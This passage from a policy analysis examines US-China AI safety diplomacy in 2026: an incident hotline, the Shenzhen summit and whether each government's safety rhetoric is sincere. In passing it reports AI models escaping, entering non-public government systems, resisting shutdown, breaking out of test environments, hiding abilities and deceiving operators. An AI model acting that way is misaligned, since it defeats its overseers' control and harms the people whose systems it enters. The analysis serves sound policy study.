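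Both conditions are hard to meet. The two governments have agreed to pass on warnings, but each can only report what its companies tell it, and neither can be sure of being told. Congress has not passed the FRONTIER Act, which includes a 72-hour reporting rule, and China's rules on reporting security incidents may not cover a model that has done no damage yet.

News of an AI incident can take months to reach a government, as happened in Australia. In June, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of the country's Medicare statistics service. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI found no evidence of access to individual patients' records. "Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach" (Information Age, November 2026) reports that nobody told the Australian government until September. Australia is a close American ally, and a channel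 to Beijing would need to work much faster.

Mistrust between the two governments predates AI. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. An official who receives an AI alert would also have to consider that it might be a cover story for a real attack, particularly because both countries' militaries and spies use AI to break into computers. The caller would need to offer some proof, such as the model's activity logs, which a company or government might not want to give a rival.

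The Cold War precedent suggests that the two governments can fill these gaps later. Washington and Moscow opened their hotline in 1963, and in 1971 they signed an agreement to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unauthorised incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon. That rule was fairly easy to write because both sides knew what a nuclear weapon was and roughly how many the other had. "AI incident" is harder to define. It could mean a chatbot that leaks personal data, a criminal who uses a model to attack a bank, or a model that copies itself abroad, and only the last is a loss of control. A narrow threshold, such as any model that enters another country's computers without a person directing it, would focus the channel much more closely on the risk that worries researchers.

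Separately, according to Xinhua, the two militaries agreed in September to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible". The memorandum could help if an AI incident looked like the start of a war, but the Chinese text doesn't link it to AI.

### Bessent's agenda before Shenzhen

Bessent gave the fullest American description of the dialogue on November 10, in prepared remarks to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. He said the meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue, which was meant to guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstandings. According to the Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he also expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology".

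Bessent's statement was notable coming from a member of Trump's cabinet. "This technology" means AI as a whole, so the phrase is broader than a promise about weapons and close to Xi's formula. A practice for keeping human judgment in command could include a way to stop a model that resists shutdown, but Bessent gave no examples. He only expressed an expectation about a future exchange, which commits nobody. He also warned that the two countries should "harbor no illusions" about their differences.

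Exchanging tests is probably the item on his list that would help most with loss of control. Both countries have laboratories that build frontier models, and each would benefit from knowing how the other checks whether a model hides its abilities. Such a test need not reveal the model's weights or how its developer trained it. According to EconoTimes, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thought cooperation might begin with limited technical exchanges that left out sensitive details, but he warned that distrust could hinder it.

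But American policy would make such exchanges difficult. The cyber benchmark is classified and the testing framework is unpublished, so officials would have to show Beijing material they had withheld from the American public or find something less secret to share. Tests for deception or resistance to shutdown might be easier to share than tests of hacking ability, because they reveal less about how to attack a network. China could offer the "frontier safety" tests from its industry ministry's think tank. But Bessent spoke only of tests before release, which might not cover internal models like the OpenAI prototype that escaped in July.

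Only the American side described this agenda. China's ambassador, Xie Feng, called at the same dinner for more cooperation in trade, technology and contacts between people. Phoenix TV, a Hong Kong broadcaster, did not report any mention of AI risk in his remarks. A speech at an anniversary dinner is weak evidence, but EconoTimes also found that China's public summary of the dialogue did not list pre-release testing or human authority over important decisions.

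### What each side reported from Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met on the afternoon of November 19, during the APEC summit in Shenzhen and three days after Qiushi published its warning about AI and human survival. Xinhua's official Chinese summary reports Xi's view that China and the United States should communicate and coordinate more, prevent AI safety risks, and ensure that AI always remains under human control (中美应当加强沟通和协调，防范人工智能安全风险，确保人工智能始终处于人类控制之下).

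The sentence comes at the end of a long paragraph, after Taiwan, trade, drugs, the return of illegal migrants and telephone fraud. In it, Xi goes further than he did in his Washington remarks by mentioning risk and asking for coordination between the two governments. The word "should" marks this as a request by Xi rather than something Trump accepted. The sentence is again about AI in general, and the summary doesn't mention the dialogue, the incident channel, testing or military decisions.

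Xinhua also reports that Trump wanted closer cooperation in farm products, energy and 超级智能, or "super intelligence". It used Trump's term when reporting his words and the ordinary Chinese term for AI when reporting Xi's. Super intelligence appears in a list of things to trade, so Trump may have had business in mind. Even so, wanting cooperation is a change from September, when he said he would rather not integrate.

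At the APEC leaders' meeting that day, Trump opposed global regulation that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) likewise contrasted his position with Xi's. But the same day, Trump also said that he and Xi wanted to work together on AI safety rules, according to News Made Clear's *Trump says he and Xi want to work together on AI safety* (2026).

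The two statements are compatible, because a president can reject rules written by 190 governments and still want a deal with his country's one serious rival. The second statement is still surprising, because Trump had called fears about AI a hoax two months earlier. It went further than anything he had said publicly about AI safety since the Hugging Face break-in, when he said he was "looking at controls". As in July, he did not describe the rules.

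Bessent filled in one of them on November 20. He told the television channel CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and called it one of the main achievements of the trip. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes three versions of the agreement, and they differ in scope:

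- humans are involved in "any military decisions that SI makes"
- AI is not "autonomous for major military actions"
- neither side launches a "major military operation" without a human being involved

The first version would cover a drone choosing its route, while the third might cover only the start of a war. "Involved" is also a weak word, since an officer with ten seconds to approve an AI's choice of target is involved in the decision but hardly controls it. The Lima statement covered a much narrower subject, nuclear weapons, but it required human control.

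The agreement is best treated as an American claim until China confirms it or the two governments publish a text. Beijing published the nuclear commitment in 2024 but did not publish this one, and Bessent is a treasury secretary who was describing a military commitment on television. China's silence does not prove him wrong, since summit summaries leave things out and Beijing may have preferred Xi's broader formula, which covers soldiers and everyone else. It may also be that Xi used that formula, Trump agreed with it, and Bessent later described the exchange in military terms.

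| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue on risks and benefits | Agreed in September | Agreed in September |
| Channel for AI incidents | Agreed in September | Agreed in September |
| Calling AI "super intelligence" | Agreed in September | Not listed; only Trump uses the term |
| Exchanging ways to test models | Bessent expected it | Not mentioned |
| Humans in major military decisions | Agreed in Shenzhen, according to Bessent | Not mentioned |
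| Keeping AI in general under human control | Bessent expected to exchange practices | Xi called for it in September and November |
| Closer cooperation on AI | Trump said in September he would rather not "integrate" | Trump asked for it in November |

### Which promises concern loss of control

The military agreement, if it exists, is about who orders an attack. It would not restrict how OpenAI, DeepSeek or any other civilian developer runs its models. It might slightly reduce the damage from a runaway system, since an AI that cannot start an attack alone has fewer ways to cause a disaster. But an AI that deceives its operators could still give false information to the person who approves the attack, and the rule requiring human involvement would not reveal the deception.

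The incident channel is the only measure in both governments' records that would deal directly with an escaped model. It would be used after people had lost control, so it could limit the harm and prevent a misunderstanding but could not prevent the escape. Preventing an escape would require something like the exchange of tests, which only Bessent has mentioned. The dialogue could cover any or none of this, because the phrase "risks and benefits" does not set an agenda.

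Published accounts of the two meetings mention no resulting funding, laws or limits on companies. Sarah Kreps, who directs the Tech Policy Institute at Cornell University, told ABC News that both sides want to avoid a catastrophe, but that their belief in AI's value for global competition makes aggressive joint action very difficult. Events around the Shenzhen meeting support this view. Three days before the meeting, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese customers rent. On his return, Bessent said the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models was for American laboratories to stay ahead.

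### Whether the dialogue has met

Both September records refer to the "next" exchange, which implies that one had already taken place. That was most likely the September 20 meeting in New York. If so, the dialogue began as an extra item in trade talks, four days before the leaders' summit that formally set it up.

The events of November are less clear. IANS took the promised exchange to mean the meeting between Trump and Xi in Shenzhen, and Bessent's speech supports that reading. EconoTimes reported that as of November 17 the two governments had not announced a separate date. Neither China's summary of the Shenzhen meeting nor Reuters' account of Bessent's interview mentions a session of officials. If the leaders' conversation counted as the exchange, the governments kept to their timetable, but the public learned only of Xi's one sentence and Bessent's disputed agreement.

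Bessent has acted as head of the American side, and He Lifeng was his counterpart in New York and attended the meeting in Shenzhen. Neither the Chinese list of results nor the American passage that set up the dialogue names anyone to lead it. If the two men remain in charge, AI will stay tied to the trade talks. The advantage is that they meet often and have their leaders' attention. But neither runs an agency that tests models, and a quarrel over tariffs could interrupt the safety talks.

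Trump and Xi are due to meet for a fourth time in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. Reuters expects them to settle the tariff cuts on about $30 billion of goods in each direction and the future of their tariff truce, but does not mention AI as an agenda item. Xinhua reports that the two sides agreed in Shenzhen to draw up an action plan for the whole relationship. Officials could use that plan to name contact points for the incident channel and define what counts as an incident.

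## Whether the official words are sincere or strategic

Xi Jinping called three times between July and November 2026 for AI to stay under human control. In September, Donald Trump denounced efforts to restrain AI as a "sick conspiracy" (Lee, 2026, *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*). On November 20 he said that he and Xi would "do some joint guardrails", according to jacquesthibs. Neither man gave up anything by saying these things, so each may have been sincere or had another motive. Budgets, rules and dates are a better guide than speeches because we would expect them to differ depending on the motive.

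### Eight explanations

| Capital | Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing | Real concern | Money, tests and duties aimed at runaway AI, even where they slow Chinese companies |
| Beijing | Winning influence abroad | The strongest words at summits and in English, with little behind them at home |
| Beijing | Loosening chip controls | Safety offers that come with requests for chips and fade once the chips arrive |
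| Beijing | The Party's habit of controlling any powerful technology | Rules that start with political content, and trust in the state's power to shut things down |
| Washington | Real disbelief | Little work on runaway AI, even where it would be cheap |
| Washington | Fear of losing a race | Cheap measures accepted, costly ones refused unless China is bound too |
| Washington | Industry influence | Policy that follows the companies' wishes, including any wish for more oversight |
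| Washington | Private concern behind public dismissal | Quiet tests and emergency plans for models that escape |

Several of these explanations can be true at once. A scientist who advises Beijing may fear losing control of AI, while a diplomat uses the phrase "loss of control" to win support at the United Nations.

An official who believes AI could escape human control might still press ahead for fear of losing a race, and it is easy to mistake that fear for disbelief in the risk. In an interview in *How China Thinks About AI* (Thompson 2026), Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said it is all over if America loses AI to China. Sheehan agrees that the two countries face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced. However, he doubts that superintelligence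 would give China a decisive advantage, and says nuclear security specialists find the idea of such an advantage hard to accept.

### Why a useful belief can still be true

China's climate policy shows that a government can sincerely believe in a risk and also gain from addressing it. Chan (2026), in *How China became climate-pilled*, argues that Beijing turned to clean energy partly because China imports so much oil and gas, and partly because officials came to believe that climate change was real and serious. As evidence for the second motive, Chan notes that China has plenty of coal, so a government that cared only about secure energy supplies would have little reason to burn less of it.

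The same history shows that a government can officially accept a danger for a long time without doing much about it. China was a founding member of the UN's climate science panel in 1988, but for years it resisted binding emissions cuts for fear of slowing its growth. Some Chinese commentators called the subject a Western "low-carbon conspiracy". Chan places the turning point in 2006, when twelve government agencies reported, after a four-year study of the effects on China, that climate change already threatened the country's food supply. Clean technology became a core part of the five-year plan in 2011, 23 years after the panel began.

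Chan concludes that Chinese officials will take large AI risks more seriously once they see them as a domestic problem rather than a foreign demand. The parallel with climate change is imperfect because China could sell solar panels to the world, and there is no comparable market for keeping AI under control.

The same reasoning applies to Washington. The Trump administration has an interest in playing down the risk because it wants American companies to stay ahead, but the risk could still be as small as Trump suggests. People in both countries nevertheless judge safety proposals by the motives behind them. JD Vance warned in Paris in 2025 that established companies ask for safety rules to hold back smaller rivals. *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster warned in 2026 that safety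 talks could become another American attempt to contain China. Even if these suspicions are correct, they are not evidence of how an AI system will behave.

### Testing words by what they cost

A costly signal is a statement or act that a government would be unlikely to make if it did not believe what it says. Let C be the cost of an act in money, speed or freedom of action. Let R be the rewards that have nothing to do with the danger, such as prestige or a better bargaining position, and S the value of the safety the government thinks it is buying. A government that does not believe in the danger puts S at zero and acts only if R is greater than C. A believer acts if R + S is greater than C. The act therefore tells the two apart only when

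R < C < R + S.

A government gives up almost nothing by making a speech, so it has reason to make one whether or not it believes in the risk. Xi's remarks on human control fit all four explanations for Beijing's position, as does his agreement to a dialogue with Washington. Trump's refusal to slow American companies is just as uninformative, because slowing them would sacrifice so much that a government that believed in the risk might refuse too. Such a government would also see little safety benefit in slowing them if it expected Chinese companies to carry on, since most of the danger would remain.

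The most useful evidence of sincerity comes from measures that cost little but bring almost no public credit, such as a bigger budget for testing or a rule that companies must report an escaped model. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argues that safety work affects America's lead so little that it is unclear whether the effect is even negative. If so, fear of losing the race can't explain why Washington hasn't taken these measures.

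Both governments have burdened their own companies over misuse or political content, but neither has imposed as large a burden over loss of control, which suggests that it ranks lower for both. In June 2026 Washington withdrew two of Anthropic's models from paying customers within days because one model's safeguards could be bypassed. Beijing has imposed content rules on its AI companies for years, and Lee writes that breaking them can threaten a developer's future business.

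### What Washington spends and requires

Congress gave CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, up to $10 million for the 2026 fiscal year (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). That is about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to the Associated Press (in ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026), which implies a British budget of around $80 million. In July the US government pledged $5 billion for AI in scientific research (Kovac, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*, 2026). Even spread over ten years, that would be $500 million a year, or 50 times the centre's budget.

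The centre may get more money. In June the House Science Committee voted unanimously for a bill that would write the centre into law and authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, said this was too little and proposed $100 million, but withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew how much was needed. He also withdrew a proposal to lift the bill's cap on how many technical experts the centre could hire. The bill would only permit the spending, and Congress would still have to provide the money separately.

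The centre has struggled to keep a director. In April the White House pushed out Collin Burns four days into the job because he had been a researcher at Anthropic, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been filling in. By October the centre had been renamed again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cited a report that three of the centre's senior officials would move to the White House and answer to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director.

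The centre has already stopped publishing its findings, and critics fear that politicians could now alter or mute them. The Associated Press reports that others argue being closer to Trump could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google and xAI voluntarily let the centre evaluate their advanced models, but it can't hold back a release. No federal law requires a developer to test for loss of control or report it. In September, after a series of reports about AI systems evading their developers, Trump asked the leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary pact. The Associated Press reported in November that the administration had not said how it would check whether they complied. The White House recommended research on AI control in July 2025, but the research had no publicly known budget when congressional staff reviewed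 its progress six months later.

Industry influence explains part of this record. Meta's chief executive and the investor David Sacks helped stop Trump's first draft order in May, and the version he signed let companies refuse testing. But lobbying can't explain the centre's tiny budget, because OpenAI had asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. Nor can fear of losing the race, since $100 million a year would not slow any American laboratory. That leaves disbelief in the risk or neglect, and Congress shares the blame for any neglect because it sets the budget.

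### Whether Washington is more serious than it sounds

Some observers think American policy is more serious than Trump's speeches suggest. Roytburg saw an early sign in September that the administration's private diplomacy didn't fully match its public position. At the United Nations, Trump had just rejected international control of AI, but his treasury secretary was proposing the incident channel with China.

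Asia Society argues more broadly that the June order begins to treat some frontier models less like commercial software and more like strategically significant technologies. It also points to the Energy Department's nuclear security agency, which has worked with the national laboratories since April 2024 to test, in a Top Secret setting, whether Anthropic's models could help someone build a nuclear or radiological weapon. The tests began under Biden and continued under Trump, even though Trump cancelled Biden's AI order and his administration quarrelled with Anthropic.

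This is good evidence that parts of the government take dangerous AI more seriously than the president does in public. It is much weaker evidence of hidden concern about loss of control, because the known secret work is about hacking and nuclear weapons. Asia Society warns that a process built around cybersecurity could mischaracterise the problem, which also includes autonomous behaviour and control of the models. Classified tests for models that escape may exist, but anyone who believes they do is relying on a lack of information.

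In November, the Associated Press reported a White House statement that Trump had set up a "Super Intelligence Force" and asked his council of science advisers for a report on risks. A president certain that the risk was a hoax would have little need for the report, though commissioning one is also a common way to postpone a decision. If the advisers cover loss of control and Trump then funds their recommendations, it will seem more likely that he is privately concerned.

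Trump's promise of "joint guardrails" is hard to interpret because his interests had just changed. He made it 17 days after his party lost both houses of Congress in the midterm elections, at a time of growing public anxiety about AI. He may have changed his mind or been responding to voters. The word "joint" fits the race explanation best, because Trump had resisted limits on American companies all year, and a president who fears falling behind China should be more willing to accept limits that also apply to China. But he didn't name any limit, so the promise committed him to little.

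### What Beijing spends and requires

China's total spending on AI safety is hard to estimate because the work is spread across ministries, state laboratories and universities. China's nearest equivalent to the American testing centre is the China AI Safety and Development Association. In 2025, a few months after the association's launch, AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reported that it had no dedicated staff, no budget of its own and no Chinese-language website. Its official address was at Tsinghua University in Beijing.

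The missing website is minor evidence for the influence explanation. When the Party promised a system for supervising AI safety in 2024, many observers expected a domestic body that would test frontier models. AI Frontiers judges that the result was mainly a platform for talking to foreigners, as that explanation predicts.

Its members do more than its lack of a budget suggests, though. One of them, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, published a detailed plan for managing frontier risks in July 2025, along with test results for Chinese and foreign models. It used the British government's testing software. In his interview with Thompson, Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute offers another reason for low spending. He thinks Chinese laboratories expect to rely on American work on alignment and security. This would be free-riding rather than disbelief in the risk, and it would leave China poorly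 prepared if the American methods didn't work.

Chinese developers do not have to test for loss of control before releasing a model. The security assessment required before a public release deals mainly with content. CAICT, a think tank under the industry ministry, runs broader safety assessments, but it invites companies to register for them (ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*). An earlier version of its benchmark included questions on "appeal for power" and "inclination for anti-humanity". The May 2025 update published results only on how often models invented facts, which all fifteen did more than 10 per cent of the time (ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*).

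China's rules on AI agents go further. In May 2026 the Cyberspace Administration of China and other agencies issued guidelines that list "operational loss of control" as a security risk, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times. Developers must improve their ability to notice improper behaviour by an agent, intervene, block it and recover afterwards. Users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions.

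A duty to "improve" is loose, because a company can almost always show that it has improved something. Still, the guidelines are better evidence of concern than Xi's speeches, because they apply to Chinese companies that would rather sell agents without restrictions, and they attract little attention abroad. Either real concern or the Party's habit of control would explain rules like these, but a wish for foreign influence would not.

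Companies tend to work on what regulators and customers ask about, and test results suggest that the pressure on developers is still mostly about people misusing AI. In May 2026, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported that, in its first-quarter monitoring, safeguards against misuse had improved while safety against loss of control had stagnated.

### Company promises and open models

Seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, signed safety commitments in December 2024 through an industry alliance that belongs to CAICT. The commitments closely resemble the ones that developers from several countries had made at a summit in Seoul that May. Chinese companies renewed and slightly expanded them in July 2025, but DeepSeek was missing from the second round.

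So far the promises have been weak. Zhipu was the only Chinese company among the original signatories in Seoul, Lee notes, and AI Frontiers found in 2025 that none of the Chinese companies that had signed by then had fulfilled the commitments. Compliance in other countries was uneven. DeepSeek reportedly tests its models for frontier risks without publishing the results, so its absence from a list of signatories doesn't prove that it ignores those risks.

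American companies have gone further than their government asked. Dario Amodei of Anthropic announced a precautionary slowdown in September, and Sam Altman said OpenAI had also slowed its development, according to ABC News. Slowing down hurts their business, so if they keep to it, it is credible evidence of what those companies believe, but it is little evidence of what Washington believes.

The sceptics' most tempting evidence is that Beijing hasn't stopped the release of China's open-weight models. Nobody can recall such a model once people have downloaded it, so one might expect a government that feared runaway AI to stop the releases. When China introduced new export controls on AI in the autumn of 2026, Concordia AI concluded that they did not mean the end of open-weight releases.

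However, people can favour open models without dismissing the danger. Zhang (2026), in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, translates a blog post by Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher who expects AI to match or surpass his specialist work within a year. Liu describes the competition as a "cruel arms race" that he has no choice but to join. He wants the most advanced AI to be open and cheap because he doesn't trust Anthropic or OpenAI to share it. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, gave a practical argument for openness. He told the UN Security Council that when his team tried to use closed American models against July's break-in, the models' safeguards blocked it, and it turned to an open Chinese model instead.

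Liu speaks for himself, not for Beijing, and he fears a few companies holding all the power, which is different from fearing that AI will escape human control. But the White House's 2025 action plan also encouraged open-weight models, so if open releases count against China's sincerity, they count against America's too. They show that neither government puts preventing loss of control ahead of market share. Still, some Chinese developers have become more careful. Concordia AI reported a staged release of GLM-5.3 in September 2026, and limits on the Kimi models' ability to help with cyberattacks the following month.

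### The case that Beijing means it

The Reuters report argues that Beijing regards AI escaping human oversight as "serious enough to plan for". It traces the idea from the first TC260 framework in 2024 through Xi's July speech to the rules on agents. It also cites Sun Xiaobo, a senior Foreign Ministry official, who said in August that China was speeding up research into broader AI legislation. Scott Singer had reached a similar view in DigiChina's forum on Xi's April 2025 speech to the Politburo, and he expected the speech to lead to new regulation soon.

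Singer's prediction was half right. A planned AI law disappeared from the State Council's list within weeks of the speech. The rules on agents came about a year later, after an article on AI safety had been added to the Cybersecurity Law. This is roughly what one would expect from officials who believe in the risk but rank it well below growth.

A Chinese expert committee wrote the formula about keeping AI under human control in September 2021, a year before Washington introduced its broad controls on advanced chips, so Beijing can't have invented it to get those controls loosened. Beijing may still use the phrase as a bargaining tool today. Loosening the controls was one of Xi's main requests at the Washington summit, according to Roytburg, so chips and AI safety were both up for negotiation there. But state-linked media have warned that safety talks might be a trap, which fits poorly with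 the theory that Beijing talks about safety in order to get chips.

Comparing audiences gives more mixed evidence. Xi used the plain Chinese word for loss of control in front of foreign guests in Shanghai, but his published remarks to the Politburo contain only the vaguer "controllable", which favours the influence explanation. However, the People's Daily gave Chinese readers a stronger warning about superintelligence in January 2026 than China Daily later gave foreigners, and TC260's most detailed account of misbehaving models is in Chinese guidance for industry. A government that cared only about its image abroad would have given foreigners the stronger warning and the more detailed account.

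### "Whose control?"

Channing Lee of the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, accepts that some people in China worry about runaway AI but thinks they have much less power than the security and industrial ministries. Lee's main evidence is an essay that Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published in September in a journal affiliated with the CAC. Chen listed six categories of AI risk, beginning with political security. He warned that a convincing fake recording of a senior leader could spread quickly and set off unrest. His remedies included stronger Party leadership and tighter management of online information. Lee questions whose control Xi means when he asks for human control.

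Chen's essay alone isn't enough to answer the question. He runs an intelligence service responsible for political security, so it's unsurprising that he starts there. Controlling content and keeping control of AI can also support each other. The party doesn't tolerate independent newspapers, and it has at least as much reason to dislike AI that acts independently. The CAC enforces the content rules and also guides TC260's framework on AI that escapes its operators' control.

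The habit of control could also make officials overconfident. The New York Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026) suggests how Beijing might respond to a rogue AI: "pull the plug", black out the internet and round up the people responsible. Few governments could do this as quickly, but like TC260's circuit breakers, it would not reach copies on computers abroad, which China's open-weight releases make more likely. Officials might therefore believe that AI can escape and still spend little on preventing it, because they trust the police to deal with it afterwards. Johanna Costigan, then at the Paulson Institute, argued in DigiChina's forum that policymakers tacitly supported very powerful AI, provided it was economically useful and had basic safety mechanisms, contrary to the common assumption that the Party would never allow it.

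Beijing's reaction to the American calls for a slowdown in September 2026 is one of the better tests of its sincerity, because its warnings about AI then worked against its interests. Amodei's proposal to slow frontier development worldwide needed China's cooperation. Lian Jye Su of the research firm Omdia said that China was "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by American companies, according to The News International's *Does China agree with US AI safety fears?* (2026). The Foreign Ministry dismissed the idea as fearmongering. If Beijing had only ever talked about runaway AI for effect, it might have dropped the subject then, since every official warning strengthened Amodei's argument. Instead, within days, TC260 published the third version of its framework, which included reports of models that resisted shutdown and broke out of test environments.

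The drafters must have finished most of that text before Amodei spoke, but the CAC could have delayed it. The episode fits well with what Sheehan told Thompson, that China's leaders judge the evidence without a conclusion in mind, while many Americans fit each new AI incident into a story about approaching superintelligence. If he is right, the leaders' concern is real but depends on events, and it should grow when models misbehave. TC260's framework did become more specific within eight weeks of OpenAI's admission about Hugging Face. There is not yet any new money or binding duty to show the same change higher up.
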